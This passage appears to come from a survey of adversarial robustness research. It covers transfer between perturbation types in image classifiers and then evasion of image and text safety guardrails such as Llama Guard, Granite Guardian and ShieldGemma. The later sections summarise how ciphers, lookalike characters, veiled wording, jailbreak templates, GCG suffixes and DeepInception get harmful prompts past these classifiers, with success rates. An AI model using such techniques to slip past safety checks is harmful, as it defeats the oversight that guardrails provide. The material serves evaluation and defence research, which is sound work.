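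The best evidence for transfer comes from studies that test it between norms. In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) reasoned that people notice changes to the main object much more than changes to the background. They used a model of human gaze to separate foreground from background, then trained a network on images perturbed with an L2 budget of 2 in the foreground and 20 in the background. For comparison, they trained another network on ordinary L2 perturbations with a budget of 2 for the whole image.

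Of the two networks, the one trained on the split budget was more robust against L-infinity attacks, which neither had trained on. Both held up fairly well against an L0 attack, which limits how many values change, and the split-budget network did moderately better when that attack was strong. It also did about 20 percentage points better against ordinary L2 attacks with budgets above 3.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the split-budget network trained on changes up to ten times as large. In Kang and colleagues' results, raising the L2 budget from 150 to 2,400 more than doubled the score against L-infinity attacks. The larger budget, rather than the split between foreground and background, could therefore account for much of the advantage. The test set for these results had only 100 images, so 20 percentage points is 20 images. Every attack in the study changes pixel values without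 moving, turning or warping the object, so the result provides little evidence about geometric changes.

Later work trains on several norms deliberately. Its usual measure is union accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under every attack in a set. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, use the L1, L2 and L-infinity balls around each image $x_i$, so that

$$\text{union accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x') = y_i \ \text{for all}\ x' \in B_1(x_i)\cup B_2(x_i)\cup B_\infty(x_i)\big].$$

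The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Measured union accuracy is an upper limit because attacks can miss failures. Union accuracy can be much lower than the accuracy under any single attack. If each of two attacks leaves 60% of images correctly classified, union accuracy is 60% when both fool the classifier on the same images and 20% when they fool it on entirely different images. Union accuracy suits security testing because an attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image.

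Jiang and Singh observe that training for a second norm can undo training for the first. When they took a network trained on L-infinity changes and trained it further on L1 changes, it lost much of its L-infinity robustness after one pass through the data. Their method, RAMP, attacks each training image under both norms. Where the network still classifies the L-infinity version correctly, RAMP penalises it for giving a different prediction on the L1 version. RAMP also trains on whichever version the network handles worse, and mixes in the part of an ordinary training update that agrees with the adversarial one.

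RAMP can leave out L2 at the usual budgets because the L2 ball lies mostly within the region spanned by the other two. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes earlier work that used the same shortcut. The shortcut depends on the norm balls overlapping, and rotated or shifted images usually lie well outside all of them.

On CIFAR-10, RAMP's best network classified 90.6% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 54.7% under L-infinity attacks, 74.6% under L2 and 57.9% under L1. Its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under all three attacks, was 53.3%. This is only slightly below the L-infinity figure, so most images that failed under L2 or L1 also failed under L-infinity. On ImageNet, the best union accuracy was 29.1%. The improvement over older methods is often small. For a small network trained from scratch,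 RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for a simpler method that trains on the worst of the three attacks. That difference is within the variation between training runs.

Jiang and Singh also tested networks on six attacks that none of the networks had trained on: L0, fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic deformation and JPEG. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Random corruptions | Fog attack | Elastic attack | Mean over six attacks | Union accuracy over six attacks |
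|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 78.2% | 41.4% | 48.9% | 46.9% | 12.8% |
| L2 only | 77.2% | 48.7% | 53.2% | 47.5% | 16.2% |
| L-infinity only | 73.4% | 44.7% | 56.6% | 46.2% | 19.1% |
| Worst of three norms | 71.0% | 42.9% | 57.8% | 49.6% | 24.4% |
| RAMP | 75.5% | 40.5% | 60.3% | 50.9% | 26.1% |
| A method built for random corruptions | 91.1% | 74.5% | 12.6% | 42.7% | 0.0% |

Training for several norms carried over to attacks of other kinds. RAMP's union accuracy was twice that of L1 training and 7 percentage points higher than that of L-infinity training. RAMP still misclassified about three in four images under at least one of the six attacks, and it did worse against fog than any of the single-norm networks.

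The last row shows that a network can have a respectable mean accuracy over the six attacks and still fail completely against one of them. That network did best by far on random corruptions, but the JPEG attack fooled it on every image, so its union accuracy was zero. L2 training has a higher mean than L-infinity training but a lower union accuracy, so which of them transfers better depends on whether the attacker can choose the attack.

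### Cheap unrealistic examples against realistic attacks

Realistic attacks are slow to run and hard to write, so developers would like to train on unrealistic examples, which are easier to produce. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) examined whether this works for text, network traffic and malware. In each domain, they trained one classifier on unrealistic examples and another on realistic ones, then tested both against realistic attacks. The table gives the share of attacked inputs that each classifier classified correctly.

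| Data | Realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | FENCE | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
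| Botnet traffic, Virut | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, the unrealistic examples came from DeepWordBug, a program that replaces characters within words. Dyrmishi and colleagues call its output unrealistic because a spelling checker caught 87.4% of its successful examples, against 7.3% of TextFooler's. For a guardrail, that label is too strong, since people do misspell words to get past filters. The comparison also makes TextFooler look somewhat more realistic than it is, because its synonym swaps often failed to preserve meaning when Morris and colleagues asked human readers. The text results are better read as a test of transfer between two structured families, from misspelling to rewording.

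On that reading, some robustness carried over from misspellings to rewording, but not much. On offensive tweets, the data most like a guardrail's, training on misspellings raised accuracy under TextFooler by about 8 percentage points, while training on TextFooler's output raised it by about 32. Extending the misspelling training from 5 epochs to 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data) did not close the gap. Training on TextFooler protected against PWWS, another program that swaps synonyms, about as well as against TextFooler itself, so robustness carried over well within the rewording family.

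In the botnet data, training on unrealistic examples appears to have protected the classifier perfectly against FENCE, a realistic attack designed to produce only valid traffic. The unrealistic examples came from an ordinary gradient search in an L2 ball, and none of them were valid traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that both attacks changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature, so training against one attack largely protected the classifier against the other.

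The perfect scores mean little without the false positive rate at the threshold in use. The researchers report performance on unaltered traffic as ROC AUC, which summarises the trade-off between recall and false alarms over all thresholds but does not give that rate. On Rbot, the AUC was 63.5, where 50 is chance.

For malware, training on unrealistic examples did almost nothing. AIMED, the realistic attack, modifies an actual Windows program and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works, which takes about 45 seconds per example. Gradient search on the program's numerical features takes 0.002 seconds, but training on the resulting examples raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Part of the reason may be that the classifier was a random forest, which has no gradient, so the researchers had to craft these examples on a separate neural network. All the examples from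 MoEvA2, the genetic algorithm, satisfied the validity rules the researchers had written down, but training on them lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.3% to 75.8%. Using four times as many examples made no difference. Examples that followed the known rules were therefore a poor substitute for altered real programs in training.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help when they change the same features as realistic ones and move inputs in the same direction by about the same distance. The malware results fit this explanation. Unrealistic and realistic changes moved inputs in rather different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.39 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), and the realistic changes moved them much farther.

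The other two domains fit the pattern less well. The similarity in direction was 0.89 for film reviews and 0.88 for the Neris traffic, yet training on unrealistic examples helped only a little for the reviews and protected the Neris classifier completely. The distances matched better for the reviews, where they were nearly equal, than for Neris, where FENCE moved inputs about four times as far. Shared features may matter more, or the spread of the examples may matter, since TextFooler's were much more scattered than DeepWordBug's. It is hard to tell these explanations apart with only three domains. A developer could still measure all of these properties on a small sample of realistic attacks before relying on unrealistic ones that take less compute.

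### Image guardrails and induced false alarms

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) tests an attack on guardrails that check an image together with a user's text prompt. The attack adds faint noise to harmless images to make the guardrail flag them, whereas most attacks on guardrails try to disguise harm. Someone who spread such images online could cause a service to refuse legitimate requests from people who didn't know the images had been altered.

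They sampled 100 everyday images each from the TextVQA and VQAv2 collections and limited the noise to 8/255 or 16/255 in the L-infinity norm. With full access to each guardrail, they searched for noise that would push it towards an "unsafe" verdict and move the image's embedding towards those of genuinely unsafe images.

An attacker who posts an image cannot know what prompt a user will send with it, so Shi and colleagues report three attack success rates. The first uses the same prompts as the search. The second uses ten generic questions, such as what the image shows. The third uses ten realistic requests that were written for each image, such as a request to edit it, and were not used in the search. For Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guardrail from Meta, the three rates on TextVQA at 8/255 were 98.4%, 76.8% and 78.4%. The first rate is about 20 percentage points higher than the others because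 the search partly fitted the images to its own prompts. The third rate is the best guide to what users would experience, and the next table gives it for all four guardrails.

| Guardrail | Before, both collections | TextVQA, 8/255 | TextVQA, 16/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 | VQAv2, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.0% | 78.4% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 0.0–0.1% | 77.5% | 79.2% | 74.0% | 78.7% |
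| Qwen-Guard | 0.0% | 80.6% | 85.9% | 78.4% | 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 0.1–0.4% | 70.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 77.2% |

The rates before perturbation are close to zero partly because Shi and colleagues kept only images that Llama Guard 3 Vision classified as safe, and replaced any prompt that caused a false alarm on the unaltered image. The first column therefore does not measure how often these guardrails flag ordinary photographs.

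Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 added only 2 to 5 percentage points, so most of the damage was already possible at 8/255. With the generic questions, LLaVA-Guard's rate on TextVQA fell from 75.4% at 8/255 to 73.2% at 16/255. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so a perfect search aimed at those questions could not do worse with the larger budget. The search probably missed some failures, and the true rates may be higher.

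Images perturbed to fool one guardrail fooled another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to differences in how the guardrails encode images. A guardrail can therefore look very robust if a tester reuses images perturbed for another model instead of running the search on the guardrail being tested.

This study measures how often norm-bounded noise causes false alarms, not how often it hides harmful content, which is what most guardrail tests measure. Blurring or compressing the perturbed images lowered the success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to between 61.4% and 71.2%. But the researchers applied these changes at fixed settings to see whether they would remove the noise. They did not search for a blur, crop or rotation that would change the verdict by itself.

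Neither Shi and colleagues nor any of the transfer studies above compare norm-bounded changes with geometric or generative ones on the same image guardrail. The results for object classifiers make some transfer plausible, but they vary too much between perturbation families to predict how much robustness would transfer in a particular guardrail.

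## Text guardrails under rewording, misspelling and encoding

Researchers have tested text guardrails against more kinds of structured change than image guardrails. In studies published in 2025, they reworded, misspelled and encrypted comments and prompts, then ran them through many of the best-known open models and four commercial services. Almost every classifier missed more harmful text after these changes. The size of the increase is less clear because some headline figures combine missed harm with false alarms, and some of the reworded texts were no longer harmful.

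### Rewording comments for commercial services

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, audited four closed moderation services: OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective API, the moderation feature of Google Cloud Natural Language, and Clarifai's text classifier. They used comments from Jigsaw, a public toxicity dataset, grouped by whether they mentioned gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation. They also used 1,147 comments from political forums on Reddit.

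Each comment was reworded in two ways. The first, back-translation, translated one randomly chosen sentence into German and back into English. In the second, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rewrote the whole comment. A comment counted as flagged if any of its harm scores reached 0.5, except with OpenAI's service, whose own verdict was used instead.

Their measure of robustness compares the share of comments flagged before and after:

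$$f = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[C(X)] - \mathbb{E}[C(X^*)]\,\big|,$$

where $C$ is 1 for a flagged comment and 0 for any other, $X$ is the original set and $X^*$ the reworded one. The table gives the result in percentage points, with the range over the four Jigsaw groups.

| Comments | Rewording | OpenAI | Perspective | Google Cloud | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Back-translation | 4.7–5.7 | 1.3–2.6 | 2.8–4.8 | 1.7–2.9 |
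| Jigsaw | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.1–31.8 | 7.3–14.4 | 8.8–16.2 | 5.4–10.0 |
| Reddit | Back-translation | 5.7 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Reddit | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.1 | 14.0 | 17.4 | 12.8 |

Rewriting by a language model shifted the averages much more than back-translation did, but back-translation also changed less text, only one sentence per comment.

### Changed verdicts that cancel out

The measure $f$ can be zero even when verdicts change. Suppose a service flags 50 of 100 comments. After rewording, 10 of the 50 lose their flag and 10 of the other 50 gain one. The service still flags 50 comments, so $f$ is zero, although 20% of the verdicts changed.

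More generally, let $u$ be the share of comments flagged at first, $a$ the share of those that lose the flag, and $b$ the share of the rest that gain one. Then

$$f = |\,u a - (1-u)\,b\,|, \qquad \text{share of verdicts changed} = u a + (1-u)\,b.$$

The two agree only when all the changes go the same way. OpenAI, Perspective and Clarifai each stopped flagging most of the Reddit comments they had flagged once GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote them. For Google Cloud, flagged and unflagged comments switched labels at similar rates, so opposite changes are most likely to have cancelled out in its figures.

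The formula also makes $f$ depend on how much a service flags in the first place. OpenAI's service kept its flag on only 35% of the Reddit comments it had flagged, so 65% escaped, yet $f$ is only 20. (If no comment gained a flag, the service must have flagged about 31% of the originals.) A service that flagged 10% of the originals could lose every flag and score 10, which would make it look twice as robust. Clarifai's low figures may therefore partly reflect a classifier that flags little. Separate rates for lost and gained flags would avoid both problems.

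Some comments were correctly left unflagged after the rewriting because they were no longer harmful. Achara and Chhabra checked rewritten harmful comments by hand and found that 19 of 200 from Jigsaw and 16 of 100 from Reddit had become harmless. Their printed examples suggest that this happened because GPT-3.5 Turbo tends to replace insults with politer words. Even if all the Reddit comments that became harmless were among those that lost OpenAI's flag, roughly 49 points of the 65-percentage-point drop would still be missed harm. This estimate assumes that the hand-checked comments resemble the ones OpenAI flagged, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

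### Rewording the response

Guardrails that check a chatbot's answers must handle a different kind of rewording, because the wording comes from the chatbot. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guardrails on paraphrased answers. Qwen 1.5, a small language model from Alibaba, answered prompts from the TOXIGEN collection, paraphrased each answer several times and discarded any paraphrase that it judged to have changed the meaning.

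The reported label flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. Flips in opposite directions do not cancel out. But the rate rises with the number of paraphrases tried, so flip rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number.

The guardrails give each answer a safety score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the answers into three bands by the score each received in its original wording: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 and above). The table gives the flip rates before any retraining.

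| Guardrail | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

(Llama Guard comes from Meta, Granite Guardian from IBM and ShieldGemma from Google. The last figure in each name is the number of parameters in billions.)

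Guardrails almost never flagged rewordings of answers they had confidently rated safe, but they passed rewordings of answers they had confidently rated unsafe a third to three quarters of the time. The confidently unsafe group may contain very few answers, since the rates for the two smaller Granite and ShieldGemma models are consistent with 5 out of 14 and 17 out of 32.

The paraphrases are also less reliable than the main text suggests. It reports that the judge's precision, the share of accepted pairs that really match in meaning, was over 90% on a standard set of sentence pairs. The appendix shows that this holds only at a confidence threshold of 98% or higher, where the judge finds 6.5% of the true paraphrases. At its ordinary setting, its precision was 64%. In one printed example, the "paraphrase" turns a formal sentence about foreign nationals into a familiar xenophobic taunt, and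 Llama Guard's safety score falls from 0.50 to 0.02, which is arguably correct.

Pinneri and Louizos ran a smaller test that didn't use a judge. They collected about 20 hand-checked ways for a chatbot to decline a request and scored them as replies to many prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every wording an average safety score of at least 0.95. But for individual prompts, rewording the refusal changed the score by as much as 0.99, almost the full scale. A refusal is harmless however a chatbot phrases it, so this is good evidence that the guardrail reacts to surface wording.

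### Training for consistent scores

Pinneri and Louizos then retrained the guardrails to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. For each set of $n$ paraphrases with scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, they compute one target $\hat{p}$ and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|.$$

The method needs no human labels, so its results depend heavily on the target. The mean of the scores, the obvious choice, gave the lowest flip rates in the ambiguous and safe bands. But it did this by raising the scores until the guardrails classified nearly everything as safe, and a guardrail that never flags anything has a flip rate of zero. In some models, no answers remained in the confidently unsafe band.

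Their preferred target depends on how lopsided the scores are. They convert the scores to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, find the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$, and compute Bowley's skewness:

$$\frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}.$$

Suppose five versions of an answer score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.50, exactly the threshold. The skewness is about 0.8, meaning a few versions look much safer than the rest, so the rule uses the 25th percentile, 0.25, as the target. It uses the 75th percentile if the scores are skewed the other way, and the 40th if they are roughly symmetric.

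With this target, all six guardrails became more consistent, and five became slightly more accurate on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

| Guardrail | Average flip rate, before | After | BeaverTails accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
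| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

A consistent guardrail can still be wrong, and both versions of ShieldGemma were wrong about half the time. The rule can also reinforce a mistake. If five versions of a harmful answer score 0.10, 0.30, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the rule sets the target at 0.85, and training teaches the guardrail to miss the harm in every wording.

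The average flip rate weights the three bands equally, regardless of how many answers each contains. Scores can also move between bands without any verdict changing. Pinneri and Louizos's results with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a constant $T$, illustrate this. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it changes no verdicts. But with $T = 5$, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69 and moves from the safe band to the ambiguous one, as do other stable scores. ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous band fell from 50% to 3% this way. Retraining shifts scores too, so some of the improvement in the table may come from answers changing bands.

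Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles absent from the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. After the training, flips from confidently unsafe to safe (missed harm) fell for all six guardrails, for example from 84.8% to 27.3% in Llama Guard 3 1B. Flips from confidently safe to unsafe (false alarms) rose for three of the six, for example from 18.9% to 26.9% in Granite Guardian 3.1 8B.

### Typos, camouflage, ciphers and veiled language

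The widest comparison of perturbation families comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 classifiers, counting 13 guardrails and two versions of the general-purpose model Mistral 7B, each with a different instruction. They used 100 plainly unsafe prompts and, as a control, 100 safe ones.

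They applied four families of change:

- *Typos* put one typing error into each keyword. There were five variants, such as a dropped letter or a neighbouring key.
- *Camouflage* disguises each keyword but leaves it legible. The six variants include removing its vowels, spacing out its letters and using lookalike characters.
- *Ciphers* encode the whole prompt with a letter-substitution cipher, Morse code or numeric character codes.
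- *Veiled expressions* replace the explicit request with euphemism or metaphor. Bassani and Sanchez wrote these by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that eight of the classifiers missed. For families with several variants, a prompt counts as missed if any variant got it past the classifier.

| Guardrail | Unaltered | Typos | Camouflage | Ciphers | Veiled |
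|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 43% | 3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 5% | 4% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 44% | 50% | 89% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| Llama Guard Defensive (NVIDIA) | 0% | 24% | 30% | 50% | 21% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 47% | 64% | 100% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% | 50% | 69% | 100% | 38% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 48% | 64% | 100% | 49% |

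Ciphers got past nearly every guardrail. Camouflage got more prompts past most models than typos did, although it had six tries per prompt and typos had five. The choice of variant matters a good deal. Each kind of typo alone got 6% to 13% of the prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B, but 20% of the prompts got past it with at least one of the five. As of February 2025, that model accounted for more than half of all guardrail downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

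With only 100 prompts, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance. Bassani and Sanchez warn that good scores on these blatant requests do not show that a guardrail would handle subtler ones.

### Robustness through false alarms

Typos and camouflage barely reduce Granite Guardian's recall on unsafe prompts, but its results on safe prompts suggest that this is because it flags prompts too readily. The next table gives recall on unsafe prompts, followed by the false positive rate on safe ones, for three of the changes.

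| Guardrail | Neighbouring-key typos | Vowels removed | Lookalike characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 100% / 62% | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 99% / 27% | 100% / 49% | 100% / 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87% / 2% | 78% / 2% | 90% / 21% |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 92% / 1% | 83% / 5% | 98% / 49% |
| MD-Judge | 72% / 0% | 50% / 1% | 77% / 13% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57% / 0% | 45% / 0% | 59% / 3% |

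When prompts contained lookalike characters, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged all of the unsafe ones but also 99% of the safe ones, so its verdicts are almost useless for telling the two apart. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts and 21% of the safe ones. That makes it a much better classifier of such text, although it would rank second if a tester counted only missed unsafe prompts.

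Flagging all garbled text may be sensible for some changes, such as missing vowels, because few people write innocent requests that way and a service can ask those who do to rephrase. It is harder to justify for typing errors, which hurried typists and people writing in a second language do make. Granite Guardian flagged between 19% and 62% of safe test prompts when every keyword contained a neighbouring-key error, though that is a lot of errors for one prompt.

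Most of the classifiers could not tell safe from unsafe requests written in cipher. With Morse code, three of the 15 flagged nearly all the safe prompts and at least 70% of the unsafe ones, and the other twelve flagged almost none of either. With numeric codes, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 29% of the unsafe prompts and 48% of the safe ones. It did somewhat better with letter substitution, flagging 26% of the unsafe prompts and 3% of the safe ones, so it can apparently decode a little. A request in cipher is dangerous only if the chatbot behind the guardrail can decode it, but Bassani and Sanchez cite earlier work that found some chatbots can.

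The tests included no veiled versions of the safe prompts. Granite Guardian's low miss rates on veiled requests, 3% to 9%, may therefore come from recognizing what the requests mean or from the same readiness to flag odd text.

### Attacks that add text

Bassani and Sanchez tested a separate group of attacks that leave the harmful request in place and surround it with other material. These include jailbreak templates, which are role-play instructions that users share online, with a slot for any request. Across 84 templates, an average of 10% of unsafe requests got past Llama Guard 3 8B. But at least one template worked for each of the 100 requests, and the same was true of eight other classifiers.

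Another attack, GCG, uses a gradient search to choose meaningless tokens to append to the prompt. It needs full access to the model. One added token fooled the 15 classifiers 44.5% of the time on average, and four tokens fooled each of them at least 81% of the time.

Another attack, DeepInception, wraps the request in a story within a story. None of the original templates got more than 2% of the unsafe requests past any Granite Guardian model. Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the templates but kept their logic. With only the most effective of five scenes counted for each request, the new wording raised the share of unsafe requests missed from 0% to 98% for Granite Guardian 3 2B and from 2% to 52% for the larger Granite Guardian 3.1 8B.

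This suggests that the Granite models had learned to recognise the published wording. With the original templates, three of the four also flagged at least 92% of safe requests in every scene, which supports this explanation. Some of the increase occurred because the new wording was a stronger attack on most models. Llama Guard 3 8B, which had not been especially good with the original templates, went from 15% to 68%.

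### Public prompts and new ones

A guardrail that has learned published prompts will do better on a public benchmark than in use. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. Most of the new prompts present a harmful request as professional work, such as academic research or a company's security audit. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones and was 85.3% overall.

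Accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison, though, because the two sets contain different proportions of benign prompts. The public set has 500 out of 1,300, and the new set has only 10 out of 145. A guardrail that flagged nothing would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, with no change in its behaviour.

Young's totals determine recall on the harmful prompts to within a few points. The ranges below cover every possible number of correct verdicts on the ten new benign prompts.

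| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
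| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard did do worse on new prompts, by about as much as Young reports. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so nearly all of the drop comes from the different mix of harmful and benign prompts. Young's claim that every model did substantially worse on new prompts holds for perhaps five of these nine.

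Young recommends judging guardrails by how little their performance drops on new prompts and ranks Granite Guardian 3.2 5B first by that standard, though it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set. The model let through just 12.5% of the harmful prompts, but for more than a third it apparently gave no verdict that the study's parser could read, and Young counts those as errors. In about a tenth of its responses, it answered the prompt like a chatbot, as Nemotron Safety did in 13.6%. A developer who blocked every prompt without a clear verdict would get much higher recall but also more false alarms.

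### Contamination or difficulty

Young suggests that training-data contamination may explain the gap, meaning that developers trained the guardrails on the benchmark prompts or close copies. This is plausible because the role-play jailbreaks in the public set date from 2022 and 2023, and anyone assembling training data could have found them. But Young concedes that the study cannot prove contamination was the cause.

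Young also deliberately made the new prompts harder than the public ones, which tend to state the harm outright. The ten guardrails were wrong 96.8% of the time on the 28 prompts with a corporate setting. The label on at least one of the printed examples is debatable, because the prompt asks which measures protect against social engineering, and many policies would allow that question. Young's annotators nearly always agreed on the labels, but a different label may be correct under another policy.

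Kang and colleagues generated the prompts in *POLY-GUARD* from written safety policies instead of copying existing benchmark questions. With no attack applied, Llama Guard 3 8B caught about half of the violations in the social media section, 17% to 18% in human resources and 7.5% in code generation. A change in subject matter could therefore cause a fall like Qwen3Guard's, even if the model had not memorised any prompts.

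The reworded DeepInception templates come closer to isolating memorisation, because the requests and the logic of the attack stayed the same. A tester could reword benchmark prompts in the same way, have people confirm that each is still as harmful and explicit as the original, and compare recall on the two versions. A large drop in recall would then be hard to attribute to a difference in difficulty. It could still come from ordinary sensitivity to wording, so the tester would also want original and reworded versions of similar prompts that had not been published before the guardrail was trained. If rewording lowers recall more on the public prompts than on the unpublished ones, contamination is the likelier explanation.

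### Repairing a guardrail with small adapters

Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, tried to make existing guardrails robust without retraining them in full. They froze Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, both with 8 billion parameters, and added a small network just after the layer that turns tokens into vectors. If $x$ is the original vector, the rest of the model receives

$$\tilde{x} = x + \gamma\,\Delta(x),$$

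where $\Delta$ is a correction learned by the small network and $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at or near zero. At the start of training, the guardrail therefore behaves as before. Similar corrections adjust its attention, which determines how much each token influences the others, in every fifth layer. A filter in the first few layers removes rapid variation along the text.

Lv and colleagues trained these additions on 600 examples, half of them altered to fool the guardrail, and tested them on 12 attacks, including added suffixes, swapped words and rewritten sentences. The table gives accuracy averaged over the attacks, with 100 examples for each attack on each dataset.

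| Guardrail and dataset | Attacked, before | Attacked, after | Unaltered, before | Unaltered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 2.8% | 94.2% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3, XSTest | 2.0% | 92.3% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3, AdvBench | 22.2% | 86.8% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 2, BeaverTails | 5.2% | 95.1% | 100% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 2, XSTest | 14.8% | 84.4% | 100% | 94% |
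| Llama Guard 2, AdvBench | 1.0% | 77.8% | 100% | 94% |

The gains are large, although on AdvBench Llama Guard 3 gains about 65 percentage points, not the 90 that Lv and colleagues quote for the method in general. Their claim that undefended guardrails score 3% or less is wrong for that dataset. STShield, a chatbot defence that they adapted for comparison, averaged about 70% with Llama Guard 3. Rewritten sentences remained the hardest case and produced the two weakest results on AdvBench, 66% and 73%.

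The adapters add less than 0.1% to the number of parameters and about 2% to the delay. Most of the gain came from the correction to the word vectors. Under five of the attacks on BeaverTails, the original Llama Guard 3 was right 0% to 18% of the time. The word-vector correction alone raised this to between 58% and 72%, and adding the attention corrections in every fifth layer raised it to between 94% and 98%.

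The adapted guardrails lose 6 to 8 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered text. The original guardrails' starting accuracy of 100% is inflated, because Lv and colleagues trusted a label only if Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human all agreed on it, which excludes the cases Llama Guard 3 got wrong. They also report accuracy without separating missed harm from false alarms. Given the Granite Guardian results, tests on altered versions of benign prompts are needed to show whether the adapted guardrail recognises disguised harm or has learned to flag text that looks tampered with.

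The adapters were also trained on examples from the same three datasets as the test, covering the same three broad kinds of attack. Lv and colleagues don't report holding back any attack from training or running a new search for attacks on the adapted guardrail. As with image guardrails, reusing inputs that fooled another model probably makes the adapted guardrail look more robust than it is.

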